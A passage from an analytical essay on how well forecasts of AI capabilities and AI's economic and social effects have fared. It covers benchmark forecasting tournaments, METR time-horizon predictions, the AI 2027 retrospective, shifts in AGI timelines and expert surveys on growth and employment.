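Evidence about long-range forecasting in general is also scarce. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* attributes this mainly to the time a proper experiment takes, which is at least ten years. Most people therefore argue from a few famous successes or failures. Old forecasts are also often too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy notes that even a precise one can't be checked if nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more.

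One study did wait to see whether long-range forecasts came true. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the probability that particular borders would change or regions would secede. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

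The study used the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The table gives the average scores across all three periods. The last column shows the score from giving every question the same probability, the overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

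| Subject | Experts | Non-experts | Same probability for every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts removed more than half of the error in the last column and the non-experts about a quarter. On borders, both groups removed about a quarter, and expertise made no significant difference. Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, but the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. Expertise therefore improved 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, though both looked like reasonable subjects for experts.

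These results count against the claim that all long-range forecasting is worthless, but the study was small. Tetlock and colleagues had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 of them were nuclear experts. Answers came in steps of ten percentage points, so a forecaster who thought an event had a 3% chance had to answer zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. Of the countries on the list, only India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) changed their nuclear status. The researchers calculated that the experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired the bomb, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

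The study's findings apply better to some AI questions than to others. A country's decision to let software prescribe drugs by 2040 would, like a decision to build a nuclear weapon, develop slowly and with visible warning signs. The date of a breakthrough in AI research is harder to forecast because the breakthrough would come faster and without such signs.

### Forecasts that alter events

Forecasts about society can affect society, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect" in his autobiography, *Unended Quest*. In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father. The prophecy helps to bring this about, because his parents abandon him to prevent it, and he grows up without knowing who his father is and kills him in a quarrel. Popper at first thought this effect separated the social sciences from the natural ones, but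 he later decided that expectations play a similar role even in biology.

Moore's law is the best-known case in computing. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate, and the American semiconductor industry later built its technology plans around the trend. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that it became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it had to keep up or fall behind. Forecasts that extended the trend therefore depended partly on engineers continuing to believe in it.

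A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. McDonough argues that Marx's theory did this, because capitalists could read about the weaknesses of capitalism and change their practices to avoid a revolution.

Forecasts about AI can help make themselves true or false. A prediction of rapid progress can attract the money and talent that make progress rapid, or it can alarm a government into slowing progress down. Company heads who considered holding back job listings in 2025 could have helped a forecast of job losses come true. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to an earlier date and called for an industry-wide pause. If governments or companies agree to a pause, the forecast will miss its date partly because people believed it.

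Governments also plan with scenarios that are not presented as the most likely future. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that officials have used an earlier set, from 2023, to test policies across government. Its foreword describes the way AI's transformation will unfold as "highly uncertain". A scenario can change events even if nobody thinks it is a forecast, because officials who test a policy against a wave of redundancies may then rewrite the policy.

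A public forecast can sometimes be accurate even if it changes the chance of the event it predicts. Suppose there is a 60% chance of mass layoffs by 2030 if nobody publishes a forecast, and that every two percentage points in a published forecast prompt enough government action to lower the chance by one point. Publishing 60% would lower the chance to 30%, making the forecast far too high, while publishing 40% would lower it to 40%, making the forecast correct. The forecaster has to predict the government's reaction as well as the layoffs, and nobody knows the size of that reaction nearly as precisely as this example assumes.

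Self-fulfilling forecasts can be harder still. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, but if they expect it to survive, it may survive. Either forecast would be correct if people believed it, so a forecaster cannot choose between them from the bank's finances alone. Investment in AI may be partly self-fulfilling too, since laboratories can afford larger computers only while investors expect those computers to pay off.

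### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI much smarter than people would be lethal if anyone built it with today's methods. They are confident about that outcome but not about when such AI will be built. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their website If Anyone Builds It, divides predictions into easy calls and hard calls, and puts the date among the hard ones. They give the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who first foresaw nuclear chain reactions. He helped to warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but could not have predicted that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

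They also point to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's date for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. So large a shift shows that the community did not know the date in 2021, and it may not have known it in 2023 either. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating ignorance of the date as a reason to relax, since the event could come early just as easily as late. They expect that nobody will know the date until it is too late to act, and they want governments to act without knowing it.

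A forecaster can predict an outcome without predicting its date when every possible path leads to that outcome. In Arthur's model of competing technologies, one technology takes the whole market on every path, so an observer can be sure that this will happen. But the observer has only an even chance of naming the winner, which depends on the order in which buyers arrive.

Critics can object that disaster from AI looks more like the second statement. Experts disagree about how AI would improve after reaching human level, and Sarma and colleagues describe three positions. In the first, progress is fast but continuous, so people see weaker systems transform the economy first and have years to develop safety measures. In the second, AI automates research inside a laboratory and becomes far more capable within months, before outsiders can respond. In the third, bottlenecks leave a decade or more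 between AI that can do all research and AI that far surpasses people. The chance of a good outcome seems to differ greatly between these paths, so anyone unsure which one AI will follow should be less confident about the outcome.

A defender of the easy call could correctly reply that more time will not help unless somebody learns how to control such systems. But whether researchers would learn this within ten extra years depends on the growth of knowledge, which Popper thought could not be predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim begins with "if anyone builds it", so it has the conditional form that Popper accepted. In physics, though, such claims rest on laws that people have tested many times, and nobody has tested this claim.

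The same objection applies to milder predictions. Even if it is easy to predict that AI will eventually do most office work, the form of the disruption remains uncertain, because whether the people who did that work end up poor or comfortable depends on how quickly the change happens, who owns the systems and what governments do in the meantime.

### Probabilities without known odds

Someone who accepts all of this can still give probabilities, and can keep them consistent even without special knowledge of the subject. Tetlock and colleagues give the rule for combining risk over time: if an event has the same probability *f* in every period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of some disruption in the next five years and expects the risk to stay the same should therefore give it 19%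 over ten years and 41% over twenty-five. Many people underestimate how fast such risks add up. If better AI makes the event more likely each year, the ten- and twenty-five-year figures should be higher.

Sceptics can fairly reply that a consistent set of numbers may still be wrong, and that a figure such as 41% implies more knowledge than anyone has. Knight's second judgement partly answers this, because forecasters can also say how far they trust their estimate, for instance by giving a broad range of dates. Estimates can also be useful without being precise. Suppose a government could spend £1 billion preparing a wage insurance scheme that would save £10 billion if mass layoffs came before 2030. Preparing it is worthwhile if the chance of such layoffs is above 10%, so two advisers who put that chance at 20% and 60% should both recommend it.

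If a third adviser said 5%, the government would have a reason to look for better evidence before spending the money. But it can't avoid the question by declaring the future unknowable, because it still has to decide whether to fund the scheme, and on these figures refusing makes sense only if the chance is below 10%.

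## How earlier forecasts of AI capability compare with what happened

A government whose advisers give it chances of 5%, 20% and 60% will want to know whose earlier forecasts came true. Few forecasts of AI's social effects have reached their target dates, but many forecasts of AI's capabilities have.

### Ninety-five old predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. It reported that experts contradicted each other, and that their predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like old predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

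The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace, who later led the large survey of AI researchers, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the two researchers had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority". Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

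| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups did differ, but this doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* points out that optimists are more likely to become experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. It concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative. Sarma and colleagues were still quoting the uncorrected finding in 2026.

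Forecasters have often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away, and people joke that it is always twenty years away. The joke is fair for a prediction made in 1970, but one made in 2012 pointed to 2027–2037, which many forecasters now think is about right.

### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022

Forecasts of benchmark scores are much easier to check. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored about 50%.

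Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, but the results fell close to the middle of Steinhardt's own forecasts. The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, was at the 66th. It was therefore possible to learn from the first miss.

The most thorough test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

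| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, and the superforecasters did worse. How much worse depends on whether the four results count as separate mistakes or as one. If the results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would show that the experts gave the whole set a chance about 65 times as high as the superforecasters did. But anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have got all four wrong together. Counting them as one mistake means comparing average probabilities, and the experts' average was only 2.5 times as high as the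 superforecasters'. That is real evidence that the experts forecast better, but it is not overwhelming.

The experts' advantage disappeared when the institute scored all 38 questions. On questions in their own fields, experts were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. One reason may be that experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The AI results therefore don't show that experts should always overrule superforecasters.

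Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favors such rules. Taking the median of all the forecasts greatly improved accuracy. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This modestly supports starting from a trend in capability when forecasting, at least over two or three years.

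### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, along with members of the public and 60 superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

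An AI agent's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. The panel predicted the longest such horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median prediction for the end of the year and was within half an hour of the other two.

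The forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, which is close to the long-run rate and slower than the recent one. It is harder to understand why the experts gave an even chance that an AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. That is only 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, so they in effect predicted that each doubling would soon take two and a half years or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037.

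If the 80% horizon has kept to the November pace since May, doubling every 3.6 months, it passed eight hours in early October and reached about ten and a half hours by 20 November. That would be three times what the panel expected for December. The exact figure is less certain than the direction, because METR had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the title of the update by Kinniment and colleagues describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

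People closer to the work made the same kind of mistake. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. She had deliberately gone above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. By early March she already felt that her forecast was "much too conservative". METR's November estimate of about a working week was well above her median but near her 80th percentile, so it was surprising but not a serious failure of her forecast.

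The panel also forecast when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

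The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing this century that AGI has arrived, and so leaves out the 20% chance that it never does. Including that possibility gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The chance reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, assuming that probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but 2050 is probably several years too early as a summary of what the experts believe.

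The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, a far more aggressive forecast than the panel's. The panel's requirements on price and commercial release would make its date somewhat later, but not by decades. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's report on Anthropic, so its next answers will show how much such evidence changes the forecasts of people who do not already expect rapid progress.

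### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven mathematical problems. In 2025 the panel estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Reynolds's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the median for 2030 was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave a probability of 30% or less even for 2040.

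AI needed about a year to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its systems had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases (Freiberger, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, 2026). *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem* (Smithsonian magazine, 2026) reports that a group of AI agents found a case in which a vortex spirals inwards and stretches until the equations break down, and that OpenAI checked the work with the proof-checking language Lean. In November, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

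Even so, the panel's forecast for 2027 may prove excellent, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Recognition requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, found this rule and cut his estimate for 2027 to 2%. Because of the two-year wait, nothing that AI proved in late 2026 can qualify before late 2028. The only Millennium problem solved earlier, the Poincaré conjecture, took seven years from publication to the award. A similar delay would make "no" the correct answer for 2030 as well.

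Forecasters are hard to score in this case because someone who thought AI hopeless at mathematics and someone who expected a proof in 2026 could both have given 2% for 2027, and will receive the same score. The answers for 2040 are more informative, since the paperwork should be finished by then. A probability of 30% or less for that year now looks far too low.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), has fewer procedural requirements. The AI must work independently and the solution must be published in a peer-reviewed journal, but there is no two-year wait. In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, the question's 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave only a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030. The sample is small, and the forecasters may have expected disputes over the word "independently", but they still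 seem to have underestimated AI capability, not only overestimated procedural obstacles.

Mayland's estimate for 2030 was 40%, about twice the panel's median. The largest influence on it was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which pointed to mid-2026. A rival company solved one about two months after that. Hassabis had a product to promote, but on this occasion he was worth believing. This is a reason not to automatically dismiss company heads' forecasts about what their own laboratories can do, though one good forecast does not establish that they are reliable forecasters.

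### How AI 2027 has held up

*AI 2027* is easier to check than most scenarios because it contains many dates and numbers. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, compares actual progress on each quantity with progress in the scenario, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace during 2025 at about 65%. By August, the project's estimate was roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined.

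The result depends a good deal on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category of prediction gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters also graded their own predictions, but they published each one with its result in a spreadsheet and chose one of the less favorable averages.

The results for 2025 were mixed:

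- *Software benchmark:* The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- *Revenue:* OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- *Valuation:* OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. Leading companies in the scenario had reached that value in June.
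- *Time horizon:* Growth ran at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's original model, but at only 66% of the curve in the graph it had published, which contained an error.

Respondents to a separate survey of AI forecasts for 2025 made errors in the same directions. They expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, when the best score was 81%, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. In previous years, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

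The scenario correctly predicted that in mid-2025 personal-assistant agents would appear but struggle to find users, while coding agents would begin to change programming. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, judges its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very close as well. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. In the scenario, the Chinese government has by then brought the country's AI projects together and made computing power a high priority, but the group saw no sign that this had happened. The more technical predictions about China were reasonable. The scenario had Chinese models about six months behind, and one benchmark comparison put the gap at four months. The largest numerical error concerned how important an issue the public considers AI to be. The survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no increase. The group thinks the survey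 may have been a bad choice, since AI does seem more prominent than it was a year earlier.

Critics think the overall grade is too generous. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objects that the 65% mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that coding uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Naam found that the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. Both criticisms concern how useful AI is at work, which matters more for disruption than benchmark scores do.

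Lifland and colleagues then used METR's November report on Anthropic to calculate that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Within a year, their assessment of this speed-up, the quantity they care about most, had gone from far behind schedule to well ahead. AI did improve quickly in between, but such a large swing also shows how poorly anyone can measure the speed-up. I would be wary of treating either assessment as settled, or of basing policy on one of them.

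### Why forecasters keep changing their dates

In 2023 and 2024, forecasters moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Metaculus forecasters made a similar shift.

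In 2025 many well-known forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Lifland and Amodei, moved their forecasts later. Some had thought very rapid progress possible that year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Horizons were still doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically, so progress had sped up even though it disappointed people.

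Between January and April 2026, all the prominent forecasters with at least two published dates who revised their forecasts then moved them earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and pointed out that they had promised to revise in both directions. By November they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

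That month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, long one of the better-known people predicting slower progress, changed his mind too. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. His forecast therefore depends on whether other fields follow, and they may not do so at the same speed. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models still did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

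Forecasters can reasonably change their forecasts, but a well-calibrated forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of the next change. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and expects next year's evidence either to raise this to 50% or to cut it to 10%. The 30% makes sense if the two are equally likely. If the rise is three times as likely as the fall, the average of the possible future estimates is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10%, or 40%, so the forecaster should say 40% today. Someone who revises upwards year after year has probably been leaving out something they could have known.

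The test is slightly different for median dates, because time passes. If an event has a constant 5% chance of happening each year, its median date is always about thirteen and a half years away, so it moves one year later for every year the event doesn't happen. Some drift towards later dates is therefore normal before an event. Repeated moves towards earlier dates are more suspicious, since each one requires surprising news.

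A run of revisions in the same direction doesn't prove that forecasters are badly calibrated. Many small revisions one way can balance the risk of a rare large one the other way. Forecasters also read the same results, so ten people who bring their dates forward after the same model release give little more evidence of bias than one person would. Survey medians can also shift because different people answered. Even with those allowances, the revisions of 2021 to 2024 look too large and too consistent to be bad luck, and they match the underestimates in the tournament. The reversal in 2025 looks more consistent with good calibration. Because of it, a forecaster can't correct for the usual bias just by subtracting a few years from today's median. Anyone who did that in early 2025 would have adjusted in the wrong direction, since forecasts moved later for most of the year.

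### From capability to social effects

Someone who predicted all of these benchmark scores correctly would be worth listening to about the next benchmark, but it is much less clear that this holds for wages, schools or elections. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-run questions and their views on the long-run risks to humanity. Accurate forecasters were spread across the range of opinion, so their short-run accuracy cannot be used to decide which long-run view to believe.

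Forecasters of benchmark results can also extend an existing trend and check their forecasts against a score on a known date. Social effects depend on what employers, voters and regulators do with the technology, and there is often no agreed way to measure them. In the panel's 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be somewhat or very positive, but it is hard to see what result would settle who was right. *AI 2027* was most accurate on coding and revenue and least accurate on public opinion and the Chinese government's behaviour, as one would expect if forecasting social effects takes different knowledge from forecasting benchmarks. A single scenario can only suggest this, and the target dates of several of the best-known forecasts about jobs have not yet passed.

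News about capability has also changed expert opinion about dates more than about effects. The panel rates AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute found that about three-quarters of those who answered both times changed their rating by no more than one point.

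The 2027 figures for self-driving taxis will test two forecasts. These taxis made 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert on the panel expected 7.3% in 2027, which requires the share to triple each year. Mayland expected 2.2%, which requires it to double each year. His reason, quoted by Reynolds, is that capability builds up faster than society puts it to use, one city and one regulator at a time. If the share keeps doubling, it will reach 17% in 2030, and if it triples every year, it will pass 60% in 2029.

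## Whether very capable AI would transform the economy quickly

Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030, yet one may expect growth slightly above its usual rate while the other expects output to double every three years. Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasters disagree both about what AI will be able to do and about how it would affect the economy. News about AI capability can narrow only the first disagreement.

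### Forecasts that hold AI progress fixed

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, designed a survey to separate these two sources. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public filled in a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. They forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, both as they actually expected it to develop and on the assumption that one of three scenarios describes AI in 2030:

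- *Slow:* AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- *Moderate:* AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- *Rapid:* AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and it can compress years of research into months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

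The scenarios describe what AI can do, so respondents could assume that regulation or slow adoption would keep these systems out of use. But a capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth in 2045–49 and labour-force participation in 2050. Participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

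| Group | Growth, as expected | Growth, if AI progress is rapid | Participation, as expected | Participation, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

For the years to 2030, every group expected growth of about 2.5%, slightly above most official and private forecasts, which are close to 2%. The economists expected this modest growth even though they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. They explained it mainly by how long earlier technologies took to be adopted, and also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

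In a scenario of rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–29. That forecast is little guide to the effect of very capable AI, which might arrive only at the end of that period. For 2045–49, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year, even though machines would by then have been better than people at most tasks for about two decades. America averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. Still, an extra percentage point of growth a year would make the economy of 2050 25% larger, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

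The economists also forecast what form the disruption would take. If AI progress is rapid, they expect skilled trades and industrial jobs to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, and care and service jobs to grow from 46% to 57%. White-collar jobs would stay at about a fifth. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%. Unemployment would reach only 6%, because most displaced workers would stop looking for work and so would not count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in labour force participation, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

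Economists and the public differ more about policy than about the forecasts. Of six policies, retraining was the most popular among economists, with 72% in favour. Only 14% of economists supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public.

The survey has some weaknesses as a guide to expert opinion. Only about 3% of the experts invited finished it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had classed as well known. Giving more weight to under-represented regions and levels of experience made little difference to the results, but this can't correct for other differences between experts who were willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire and those who weren't. The survey page also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards historical values.

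### What the disagreement is about

Karger and colleagues then asked how much of the disagreement about the economy comes from disagreement about AI. They used a *variance decomposition*, which works as follows:

1. Each respondent gives a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for an outcome such as growth. The researchers fit a probability distribution to these numbers for the rapid scenario, and calculate another for the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
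2. They pool everyone's distributions and measure the total variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.
3. They divide the variance into a part that exists within each scenario and a part that exists because the scenarios have different average outcomes.
4. They divide each of these parts again, into individual uncertainty and disagreement between people.

They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, and both expect it to raise growth enormously, from about 2% to 8% or 6%. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects for 3%. The real economists' answers looked very different:

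| Source of variance | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

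Over four-fifths of the variance in the 2030 growth forecasts comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. The rest is disagreement between economists, about 98% of which concerns what happens to the economy within a given scenario.

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), which compared 14 published forecasts whose estimates of extra annual growth ran from 0.07% to 30%. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote, in a passage Karger and colleagues quote. On this view, forecasters who agreed about AI's future capabilities would mostly agree about growth too.

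The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the published forecasts make very different assumptions about AI, and the survey removed most of this difference by having all respondents consider the same three scenarios. One of the lowest published forecasts assumes that AI will affect less than 5% of tasks within ten years, while one of the highest assumes that it will do every task within twenty.

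The economists in the survey also expected rapid progress to change growth only a little, so their disagreement about its likelihood contributed little to the variance in their forecasts. In the decomposition, this contribution equals the variance of the stated probabilities multiplied by the square of the gap in expected growth between the scenarios. The published shares imply a gap of about one percentage point. If economists expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same disagreement about its likelihood would contribute a hundred times as much, which is more than their disagreement about effects contributes now. So Cunningham's claim could be true of people who expect AI to cause explosive growth, even if it is false of most economists.

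The 16.1% is also too high as a measure of disagreement about very capable AI. About two-thirds of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where opinions on trade or ageing may matter as much as opinions on AI. The other 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario, though part of that could arise because people imagined different AI systems when they read the same description. But 5.6 points is still almost twenty times the contribution from disagreement about how likely the scenarios are, so the survey's main finding holds.

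A second survey supports this. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to its regular expert panel. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but the growth forecasts were nearly the same.

Some respondents may have accepted the rapid scenario without thinking through its consequences, and then forecast something close to the economy they know. Even a specialist can do this. Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft, that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what the world would be like if computers could do everything that people can. When he did ask, he concluded that "things would go bananas". Alternatively, respondents may have had good economic reasons for expecting modest growth, which the models behind the published forecasts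 help to assess.

### The growth-accounting calculation

The simplest of these models multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × saving per task × labour's share of cost.

Suppose AI halves the labour needed for a tenth of all tasks, and labour makes up 60% of the cost of those tasks. Total costs then fall by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, so the same resources can produce about 3% more.

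The economist Daron Acemoglu used this method in the best-known sceptical forecast, published in 2024. He took one estimate that AI could help with about 20% of American tasks, and another that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of all tasks. With a saving of 27% per task and a labour share of 57%, the gain is 0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57, or 0.71% over the decade.

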